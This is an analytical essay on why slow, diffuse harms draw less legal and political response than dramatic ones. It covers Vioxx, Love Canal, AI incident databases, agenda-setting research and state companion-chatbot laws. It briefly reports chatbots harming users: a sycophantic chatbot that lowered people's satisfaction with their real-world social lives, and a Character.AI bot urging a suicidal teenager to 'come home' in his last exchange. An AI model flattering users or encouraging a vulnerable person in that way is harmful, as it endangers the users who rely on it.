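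Estimates of the damage Vioxx caused vary enormously. The best known is in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004). Graham, a drug-safety official at the FDA, the US medicines regulator, told a Senate committee that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He calculated that range by applying the risks in Merck's trials to the number of Americans taking Vioxx. His own study of patient records had produced a figure of about 28,000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide, which is roughly the excess in the placebo trial, 16 per 1,000 patients, multiplied by 80 million users. That is surely too high, because many users took Vioxx for much less time than the trial's patients did.

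Even 28,000 is more than twice the number of children that thalidomide is known to have injured. The difference in total harm is smaller than these counts suggest, because a heart attack in old age takes away fewer years of healthy life than a severe malformation at birth. Graham evidently thought his total was too hard to picture, because he asked the senators to imagine two to four airliners crashing every week for five years.

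He also objected to the standard of proof. In his account, FDA managers treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), the published version of his study, reported that Vioxx users on standard doses had 47% higher odds of serious heart disease than users of a rival drug. Even though the study included 8,143 cases of heart disease, this result narrowly missed the conventional 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.054). A looser threshold would have made the result significant, but it would also have cast suspicion on a larger number of harmless drugs, which patients lose if regulators withdraw them by mistake.

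### What a court requires

In an American civil case the plaintiff must usually prove that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the injury. When the only evidence is statistical, that means a probability above 50%. If users of a product face RR times the background risk, the chance that the product caused a given user's injury is

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

This probability exceeds one-half only when the product more than doubles the risk (an RR above 2). The imaginary app has an RR of 1.02. In Graham's published study, the ratio was 3.58 for high doses of Vioxx, which gives a probability of about 72%, and 1.47 for standard doses, which gives about 32%. On these figures alone, only a patient on the high dose would win.

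Courts differ in how strictly they apply this reasoning. Texas courts require studies showing a doubled risk, and in 2011 the state's Supreme Court threw out a verdict for a Vioxx user's family partly because they had no such studies. Other courts give more weight to evidence about the individual, such as the lack of any other cause for a patient's heart attack. People can get compensation for this kind of harm once clinical trials have established that it exists. In 2007 Merck, the maker of Vioxx, agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims.

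Dramatic cases have their greatest advantage in individual evidence. Adam Raine's parents have a record of what ChatGPT told their son, and a jury can read it. A depressed user whose chatbot was only slightly unhelpful has no comparable evidence. Even if everyone agreed that the hypothetical app had made 2,000 of its 102,000 depressed users ill, all 102,000 could sue one by one and lose.

Federal courts in the United States also require *standing*, which means that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury. The breach of a statute is not enough by itself. In the leading case, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit reporting agency TransUnion had compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and marked 8,185 people in the lawsuit as potential matches. Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*,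 a law firm's summary, states that TransUnion sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to third parties. The Supreme Court decided, five to four, that the other 6,332 could not claim damages for the false label. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reports that Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought they had suffered harm too.

Depression and paying 80 cents too much for eggs both count as concrete injuries. The ruling mostly affects people whose injury is a mistaken score that nobody has used yet, or a greater chance of being harmed later. In *Digital Dram Shops and Intoxicating Algorithms*, Clark (2026) tries to get around the ruling by comparing digital platforms to bars that keep serving drunk customers, which American law has long held responsible. The concrete-injury requirement doesn't bind state courts, including the one in San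 Francisco where the families are suing OpenAI.

Class actions exist largely to deal with losses too small for anyone to sue over alone. One representative can sue for everyone if the questions the members share outweigh those that differ between them. After *TransUnion*, every member must have standing to recover damages, and Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court confirms that every class member must have Article III standing* (2021) predicted that this would make classes harder to certify. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court adopts robust view of Article III standing limitations in TransUnion* (2021) pointed to an earlier case in which an appeals court overturned a class certification because the judge would have had to examine each member's injury separately. Both blogs are written by lawyers who defend companies, which may have biased their views slightly. A pricing case could survive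 because the company's records show what each customer paid, but a depression case almost certainly could not, because the court would have to determine what caused each person's illness.

### Small harms that add up

In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2025), the legal scholar Sylvia Lu argues that such difficulties are typical of harms from AI, which Lu describes as ubiquitous, intangible and cumulative. Many people encounter these harms, often without noticing, and repetition makes them serious. One app that tracks a person's location reveals little, but a data broker who combines a hundred such sources can piece together that person's life in detail. An employer's software might then infer poor mental health from an applicant's old posts and deny them an interview, and the applicant would have no way of tracing the decision to those posts.

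Lu sorts the harms by whether they damage privacy, autonomy, equality or safety. Two conditions let these harms grow. *Accountability paucity* means that nobody has to answer for the harm. Within a company, one team may collect the data, another train the model and a third design the product, with nobody responsible for the result. Users also have few legal means of finding out what happened. *Algorithmic opacity* means that it is hard to see how a system works, because it is technically complex or because the company claims it as a trade secret or doesn't disclose how it manages the risks.

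One of her examples is a widely used program that scored patients' health risks so that hospitals could offer extra care to those who needed it most. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients, which no patient could have discovered from their own score. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019. They found that the program predicted the cost of people's care as a stand-in for how ill they were, and that the health system had been spending less on Black patients.

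American law can address such harms better than the rules on lawsuits suggest. Lu notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can treat a small harm to a large number of people as a substantial injury. It does not have to assemble a class of plaintiffs or prove what happened to each person. But its investigators face the same opacity as everyone else, and Lu thinks they may pursue "only a small number of the most salient harms". She points out that the FTC's AI cases have mostly involved famous companies and products, such as Amazon's Alexa. This is weak evidence, because famous products also tend to have the most users.

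Her larger argument is hard to test for a related reason. She can cite only harms that a researcher, journalist or whistleblower eventually found. These cases show that a serious harm can stay hidden for years, but not how many others remain hidden now. Some of her examples are also disputed. She treats social media as a major cause of mental illness among teenagers, but researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage mental illness it explains.

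In arguing for their Trajectory Neglect Thesis, Li and colleagues trace the neglect of slow harms to problems of observability, attribution and measurement. Slow harms are hard to observe because a user's gradual loss of confidence in other people, unlike a dangerous answer, leaves no record that can be copied and inspected. They are hard to attribute because people bring their own troubles to a chatbot. Someone who grows more isolated while using one may be isolated because of it, using it because they are isolated, or both. Slow harms are also hard to measure because researchers must decide which outcome to track, for how long and against what baseline. An average can hide a subgroup that is doing badly, but researchers who search through enough subgroups will by chance find one that looks harmed.

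Li and colleagues conclude from this only that a developer who has sampled a system's replies and found nothing unacceptable still doesn't know whether years of use are safe. They also say that repeated use is not in itself evidence of harm, since people go back to things that help them, and they cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. They also cite a four-week chatbot trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, which had about 1,000 participants. The assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to how participants fared. Those who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy.

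Some slow effects can be detected. Li and colleagues report a 2026 study in which three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters or agrees too readily, left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Measuring every participant's satisfaction requires far fewer people than counting new cases of depression. But somebody has to suspect a particular effect beforehand and decide to measure it. Li and colleagues likewise ask critics of AI to name the harm they have in mind and say what would count as evidence of it. Otherwise, people could justify restricting almost anything by claiming that its harm is too gradual to see.

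### Who complains, and who is believed

Complaints could fill some of these gaps in the data, but few people complain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions to medicines go unreported. The figure can be higher among vulnerable people. The New York State Elder Abuse Prevalence Study (2011) interviewed about 4,000 older people living in their own communities and compared their answers with the records of agencies that handle abuse cases. For every case an agency knew about, the study found about 24 that no agency had recorded. Both figures show how small a share of the total a regulator may see, but they concern different harms, so they don't prove that older people report less than others would in the same position.

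Vulnerable people are likely to complain less. Many depend on the person or institution they would complain about, as care-home residents do, and some, such as children, may not know that anything is wrong. An appeal also takes time, energy and some skill with forms, which illness and poverty reduce. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover many older Americans, patients appeal only a small share of refusals of coverage. Lu adds that poorer groups have less money for lawsuits even when they can see that a system is treating them unfairly.

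Those who do complain may not be believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads listeners to give someone's word too little weight, and people who are confused or very young are especially vulnerable to it. A computer's apparent reliability makes this worse. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from faulty accounting software. Those who said the software was wrong faced a legal presumption that computers work properly. They were mostly competent adults running businesses, and a pupil or a patient with dementia would have had less chance of persuading anyone.

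Besides facing prejudice, vulnerable people often have high background rates of the problems a product might cause, which makes its effects harder to detect and prove. Suppose 30% of the people in a care home would be depressed anyway and an app raises this to 30.2%. The increase is the same 0.2 points as before, but the chance that the app caused any one case falls from about 2% to less than 1%, and a trial would need about 826,000 people in each group instead of 356,000. Vioxx had this problem. In the British study, the patients who had heart attacks, strokes or heart failure were 74 on average, and 43% already had a history of cardiovascular disease, so a doctor who blamed their age or medical history would usually have been right.

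## From a reported case to a law: news media, campaigners and legislators

A slow harm can still become a national scandal. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, a chemical company buried about 20,000 tons of waste in the 1940s and early 1950s, then sold the land to the local school board. Builders put up a school and houses beside the dump. Residents complained for years about smells and about sludge in their basements, with little result. In 1978, after a local reporter had written about the leaks, Lois Gibbs, whose son attended the school and was often ill, began taking a petition door to door. Within months the state declared an emergency and agreed to buy the nearest 240 or so homes.

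In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that a pilot study had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists soon criticised the study, which had no proper comparison group. But two days after the announcement, residents held two agency officials in a house for several hours, and the same week President Carter agreed to help about 700 more families move. In December Congress passed the Superfund law, which set up a $1.6 billion fund to clean up hazardous waste sites across the country.

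### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses Love Canal as its first example of a costly public error about risk. In the paper's theory, people find a belief more plausible the more often they hear it, and two processes keep them repeating it.

In an *informational cascade*, people who know little about a danger adopt the apparent beliefs of others. This can be quite rational. Suppose people decide in turn whether a product is dangerous. Each has one private clue, which is right two times out of three, and can hear what everyone before them concluded. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own clue. Now suppose that the first two people both call the product dangerous. The third can work out that both their clues pointed to danger. Even if her own clue points to safety, danger is still more likely:

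odds of danger = 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1

So she agrees with them. So does everyone after her, since her agreement reveals nothing about her own clue. If the product is in fact safe, the chance that the first two people are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 4/9. If they disagree, the next two start again from even odds. The chance that the whole crowd ends up wrong is therefore

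(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

If a few hundred people had written down their clues separately and voted, the majority would almost certainly have been right. By the same calculation, the crowd will wrongly call a dangerous product safe one time in five, so cascades can explain neglect as well as panic.

In a *reputational cascade*, people repeat a belief to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. A legislator who doubts that a child-safety bill would work may vote for it anyway, and others may then take the vote as evidence that the danger is real. Kuran and Sunstein use the term *availability cascade* for the combination of the two processes, which a salient event usually sets off.

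*Availability entrepreneurs* are people who try to start such cascades. They may be activists, journalists, officials or companies, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. For example, environmental groups publicise disasters to win tighter rules, and businesses that want to limit lawsuits publicise cases in which juries awarded enormous damages. Lois Gibbs would count as one, and so would a technology company that publicises every patient its product has helped.

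Kuran and Sunstein accept that a belief spread by an availability cascade can still be true. They say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. Their verdict on Love Canal therefore depends on whether the residents were wrong about the danger, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Early studies found little clear sign of disease, but they covered too few families to rule out a modest rise. The state health department later traced about 6,000 former residents and found no overall excess of cancer, but more premature births than expected among children conceived there. Research on the law is also divided. In 2008, Michael Greenstone and Justin Gallagher found that Superfund clean-ups barely raised nearby house prices, which suggests that local people did not value them much. In 2011,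 Greenstone, Janet Currie and Enrico Moretti found that clean-ups reduced birth defects among babies born nearby by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

Officials mostly ignored complaints about Love Canal for twenty years before the alarm, and treating the case simply as a panic also leaves this out. When residents surveyed their own illnesses, the health department dismissed the results as housewives' data. The government moved the rest of the families only after the case drew publicity and residents eventually took two people hostage. If the residents were even partly right, the campaign corrected a long period of neglect, although it may then have gone too far.

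### How people play risks down

Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed a broader account in 1988, the *social amplification of risk framework*. In this framework, news of a hazard is a signal that passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, agencies, campaign groups and friends. Each station selects and interprets information before passing it on, and may make the risk seem larger or smaller. Public reactions then have further effects, including lawsuits, falling sales and new laws, which can spread to other companies and technologies.

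The framework gives equal weight to *attenuation*, in which the stations play a risk down. One example is radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. Because the gas is natural, there is no company to sue. It has no smell, its victims fall ill decades later, and homeowners who want to sell have a reason not to test for it. In later work on "hidden hazards", Roger and Jeanne Kasperson added that societies overlook dangers to marginalised people and dangers from things that those societies value. If an AI tutor slightly weakened poor pupils' reading, the harm could be overlooked for both reasons.

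Critics object that "amplification" implies that a risk has a true size with which the public's reaction can be compared. Researchers have a reasonable estimate of the risk from radon, but not of most AI harms. The framework is also so flexible that almost any outcome can be made to fit it afterwards. It is more useful as a list of places to look for distortion than for predicting which risks people will exaggerate.

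### Incident databases and the news

News coverage is one of the main ways AI harms reach policymakers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents for policymakers. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its incidents from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and the incidents it captures are probably only a subset of the total. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and editors maintain, also relies mainly on news reports, so both probably undercount slow harms.

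OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports from OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes are gaining share of coverage, some fluctuate and others are losing share, though a theme can lose share while the number of articles about it grows. According to the monitor, incidents as a whole seem to get more media attention than they used to but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether harm itself is rising or falling.

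Incident counts also don't show how many people each incident affects. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Two delivery robots that reportedly crashed into bus shelters in Chicago count as two incidents, while the chat service Discord's moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, counts as one. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of the new incidents, and political manipulation for 25. Only five concern pricing, employment or the profiling of workers and customers, where one would expect many diffuse harms.

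Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading such numbers as rates. The batch includes many incidents from Kosovo because he noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier ones. His search shows that a determined editor can find incidents the international press leaves out when the local press has covered them, but many diffuse harms get no local coverage either.

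*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found harms to workers in 57 of the database's 721 incidents. In the OECD's monitor, incidents involving workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and Ledford suspects that the monitor's reliance on news exaggerates that sector's share. A strike by Hollywood writers is easier to report on than a program that makes warehouse workers' shifts slightly worse. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that each gave priority to different AI risks. Within the United States, left- and right-leaning outlets also emphasised different risks. A regulator that uses news coverage to measure risk will therefore reach different conclusions depending on which outlets it reads.

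### Which incidents provoke a response

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used the same database to study what happens after an incident. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Its editors had tagged responses to only 48 of the incidents. The tag was meant for official statements by the companies or public bodies responsible, but Richards and colleagues found only five. Most of the other tagged reports described reactions from victims, parents, campaigners and legislators, or remarks a company had made to a journalist.

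Incidents drew responses more often when nobody knew who had built or used the system than when one known organisation had done both. Incidents with a known organisation in both roles made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents with responses. Those in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Four-fifths of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because victims had no other remedy. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the editors began tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common. The numbers are also small, as the 29% represents only 14 incidents.

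The main example is a case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students circulated in 2023. A 14-year-old student said that more than 30 girls were affected. The police never recovered any of the images, but parents organised, newspapers as far away as Britain picked up the story, and the student and her mother lobbied in Washington. New Jersey made such deepfakes a crime in April 2025. A federal law against publishing real or fake intimate images without consent followed in May.

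Harms caused by governments drew almost no response. The database includes several people the police wrongly arrested after an AI system identified them as suspects, and one man who spent nearly a year in jail on evidence from a gunshot-detection system. Richards and colleagues found only one response in this category, a change to how Detroit's police use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

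A wrongful arrest is as dramatic as a fake photograph, with a named victim, a date and an obvious injustice. If drama alone decided what people respond to, these cases would have drawn much more attention. They probably drew less because the public cares less about people whom the police suspect, and because governments are slower to restrain themselves than to restrain others.

### What moves the public

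In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which AI risks would move people to act. They showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, covering six themes overall, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about human extinction did worst. Those about inequality and mental health also did poorly, though one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score.

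Internet searches for "AI regulation" followed a similar pattern. They stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, including an open letter and an international summit, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that families linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's. Such data usually show interest relative to its peak, so "near zero" may still mean many searches. Even so, the timing fits the theory that a memorable case attracts more attention than an abstract warning.

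Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who work for organisations that want stronger AI policy, and they openly recommend using the availability heuristic to get it. Kuran and Sunstein would call them availability entrepreneurs. They have a reason to favour messages that mobilise people, whether or not those messages concern the largest harms, though this doesn't make their figures wrong.

Their results also fit the claim about salience less well than they suggest. Losing work to AI is mostly a diffuse harm, yet it ranked above everything else. People may care about a slow harm if they can imagine it happening to themselves. But focus group participants seldom connected their worries about work with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, and that kind of concern puts little pressure on legislators.

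Some critics of the AI industry also argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they still considered more likely.

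One hint of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction.

These experiments asked people to rate each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly. Trippenbach and colleagues forced people to choose, which is closer to the position of a legislature with limited time to debate bills. So dramatic warnings probably don't make people care less about diffuse harms. They could still take up time that legislators would otherwise have spent on those harms, though neither study tests this.

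### Why legislators act when they do

Political scientists rely less on emotion to explain when laws pass. In John Kingdon's 1984 theory, problems, possible solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. A law becomes likely when all three come together in a *policy window*, which may stay open only briefly. Someone who has spent years promoting a solution can then present it as the answer to a problem that has suddenly drawn wide attention.

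A disaster can open such a window. Thomas Birkland defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that affects a particular place or group, and that policymakers and the public learn of at the same time. The last condition matters because officials and industry can manage a problem quietly while only they know about it. A gradual fall in the quality of medical advice meets almost none of these conditions.

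In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments can attend to only a few things at once, so they ignore a growing problem until the pressure becomes too great, then overreact. They found that yearly changes in American federal spending since the 1940s were tiny or enormous far more often, and moderate less often, than a bell curve would predict. If governments responded in proportion to a steady flow of information, the changes should have looked more like a bell curve. This is good evidence that government attention is uneven, but it doesn't show that dramatic harms attract it.

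Voters give politicians little reason to act early. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level results in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although the two researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spent far more on relief than on preparation, so Healy and Malhotra might have missed a small reward for preparation. Voters can also see a relief cheque, whereas they may never hear of the flood that a new drain prevented. Successful AI rules have the same problem, because nobody can identify the people they saved.

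Interest groups add to the imbalance even if voters are perfectly rational. A rule that saved a million users $5 each a year and cost one company $4 million would be worth having, since it would save $5 million in all. But the company would willingly spend $1 million on lobbyists to stop it, and hardly any user would spend an afternoon fighting for $5. Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that even a user who cares has a reason to leave the work to others, because she will get her $5 whether or not she helps. The political scientist James Q. Wilson noted that such laws do sometimes pass, usually because a skilled campaigner uses a scandal to rouse people who would otherwise do nothing.

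When a child dies, the parents have more at stake than any shareholder, and two of them can testify before a committee without organising a million people. Dramatic harms may therefore lead to laws mainly because they create a small, determined group of advocates. This explanation does not depend on the identifiable victim effect, which has replicated poorly.

But legislators don't respond to every small group. Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued in 1993 that legislators treat groups according to their political power and public image. Veterans and pensioners have power and a good image, and legislators treat them well. Children have a good image but no votes, so legislators readily express concern for them and pass measures that cost little. Criminal suspects have neither power nor a good image. This would explain why the fake nudes in Westfield led to laws while the wrongful arrests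 led to almost nothing. It also suggests that "the old" is too broad a category to predict which harms politicians neglect. Pensioners as a whole are powerful, but a care-home resident with dementia probably has little more influence than a child.

### The American AI agenda

If focusing events drove AI policy, official documents should mention them. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, counted the events cited in 63 documents that the US federal government had selected as central to its AI strategy between 2016 and 2020. Almost 96% were technical advances, military or geopolitical developments, the adoption of AI by industry and government, and similar events. Scandals, disasters and protests made up the rest. Well-known cases of biased hiring software and fatal self-driving crashes hardly appeared, although 57 of the documents discussed ethics in some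 form.

These results fit badly with the idea that shocking harms set the agenda. But they come from strategy papers written before most people had used a chatbot, mostly by executive agencies whose job was to promote AI. Schiff also counts gradual developments as events, which Birkland would not. It seems fairer to conclude that, in those years, competition with China and the prospect of economic growth outweighed both dramatic and diffuse harms.

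Public discussion made some difference to what legislators discussed. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI with 1,477 by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress later did too. The same was true of tweets about innovation and the economy, but not of tweets about ethics. Congress produced only 413 tweets on AI ethics in those three years, so a modest influence would have been hard to detect.

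Legislators may respond to expert information as much as to stories. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, describes a field experiment in which a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only introduced the organisation. Stories and expert information worked equally well, according to the two researchers' LSE piece, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The experiment measured reactions to emails, not votes on bills, but the result suggests that good data on a diffuse harm can at least get a legislator's attention.

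The best evidence against the claim about salience comes from the states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, traced four early American laws that regulated AI, all of which dealt largely with diffuse harms:

| State and year | Subject | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Opened the scoring systems to public inspection |
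| Illinois, 2019, amended 2021 | AI analysis of job interviews | Required notice and consent, and later reports on applicants' race |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurance pricing | Required insurers to test for discrimination and report the results |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition | Paused purchases by police and schools and set up a working group |

None of the four laws required a famous death to pass. The Illinois bill of 2019 cleared its House committee with no witnesses or debate.

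Organised groups sometimes campaign against diffuse harms, sometimes for their own reasons, and this helps to explain how these laws passed. In Idaho, one of the main advocates was the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group whose industry stood to lose business if risk scores replaced cash bail. In Colorado, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the insurance bill, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it. Six academics supported the bill on facial recognition.

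But most of these laws were weak. Idaho's legislators dropped a requirement that the scoring systems be free of bias, and neither Illinois's reporting duty nor Colorado's insurance law included a means of enforcement. States considered more than 150 bills on AI between 2019 and 2022, and Jacobson and colleagues count only five that became binding regulation. They don't say how many of the failed bills concerned dramatic harms, so their study can't show whether bills on diffuse harms failed more often. The four cases do suggest that legislators will act on a diffuse harm without a scandal if the remedy imposes little burden.

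### Laws named after victims

Adam's Law, a measure on chatbots, follows the American custom of naming laws after victims, in this case Adam Raine. The best-known example is Megan's Law. In July 1994 a neighbour with previous convictions for sexual offences murdered Megan Kanka, a seven-year-old in New Jersey. Three months later the state required authorities to tell residents when a convicted sex offender moved in nearby, and in 1996 Congress required every state to do something similar.

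Kristen Zgoba and colleagues evaluated the New Jersey law in 2008 and found no detectable effect on sexual reoffending or the number of victims. The annual cost to the counties that supplied figures had risen to about $3.9 million. Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller reached a similar conclusion about AMBER Alerts, the public child-abduction appeals named after Amber Hagerman, a nine-year-old murdered in Texas in 1996. Most of the children recovered after an alert had been taken by a parent or someone else they knew, and were probably not in mortal danger. Griffin and Miller call such policies "crime control theater" because they respond to public demand for action but do little about the crime.

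This research mostly concerns very rare crimes, which makes any benefit hard to detect. It offers little evidence about laws that regulate a product, where legislators can change the design for every user at once. Haste is a more general problem, because a legislature that acts within three months of a death will probably write a rule that fits that death and may not ask how typical it was.

Teresa Kulig and Francis Cullen examined American laws named after crime victims and found that very few of the victims were Black, although Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be murdered. Schneider and Ingram's theory would predict this disparity.

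But a named victim can also help people who attract much less sympathy. Ryan White was a teenager from Indiana who caught HIV from a treatment for haemophilia and had to fight to return to school. He died in April 1990. By then AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, many of them gay men and drug users, and Congress had been slow to pay for their care. That August it passed the Ryan White CARE Act, which now funds care and support for more than half a million people a year, most of them in circumstances very different from his.

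## Companion apps: rapid laws after the deaths of teenagers

A companion app is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The American company Luka launched Replika, one of the best known, in 2017. Character.AI, where users talk to invented or borrowed characters, opened to the public in 2022. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for the same purposes.

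Italy took the first government action against a companion app without a death to prompt it. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because the app had no real age check, gave children sexual replies and might endanger emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority could act quickly because it already had power over unlawful uses of personal data and did not have to prove that Replika had injured anyone. The case counts against the idea that regulators always wait for a tragedy, although press reports of sexual conversations helped prompt the order.

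The following month, newspapers reported that a Belgian father of two in his thirties had died by suicide after long conversations about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza. His death made news in many countries, but two more years passed before any American state had a law on companion chatbots.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The California Legislature's analysis *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) reproduces some of his messages. When Setzer wrote plainly that he thought about killing himself, the chatbot told him not to. In their last exchange, he spoke of coming home to it, and it urged him to come. Software that looks for explicit talk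 of suicide might have caught the earlier message but missed the last exchange.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

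Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Within about a week, OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from keeping people engaged. Such orders gather information and carry no penalty for past conduct. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the FTC's order, since Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.

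The litigation has grown since. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The father of the 15-year-old in the headline, Mathias Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, a detail nobody could have recovered from conversations with a human friend. Eight states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common. The eight suits are therefore closer to one case than to eight independent judgements that the company broke the law.

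### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025, as part of its budget. California's SB 243 attracted more attention, and its history is better documented. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the proposal to 30 January 2025, about three months after Garcia sued. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, said the Florida teenager's death had shown how dangerous the technology could be for children.

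The early bill covered much more than suicide. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), which analyzes the July version, companies would have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. They would also have had to pay for regular outside audits and remind users of all ages every three hours that the chatbot was not human.

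Legislators had dropped the rule on engagement by early September. On 4 September, nine days after the Raines sued, they removed the outside audits and limited the three-hourly reminders to users a company knows to be minors. One campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew its support, calling the remainder "little more than value signaling". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October, still required a crisis protocol for every user. Legislators therefore kept the part that responded to the deaths but dropped most of the parts that addressed slower harms.

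Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. He promised to work on a better one in 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, but dropped it after other campaigners objected. Legislators built on the measure's framework to write SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The final Senate vote was 39 to 0, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

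The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in a single year. By 1 September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Three of these, in New York, California and Hawaii, were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Technology companies have tried to shape the rules. Google, for example, has helped write some of them while seeking exemptions for its own products (McQue, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, 2026).

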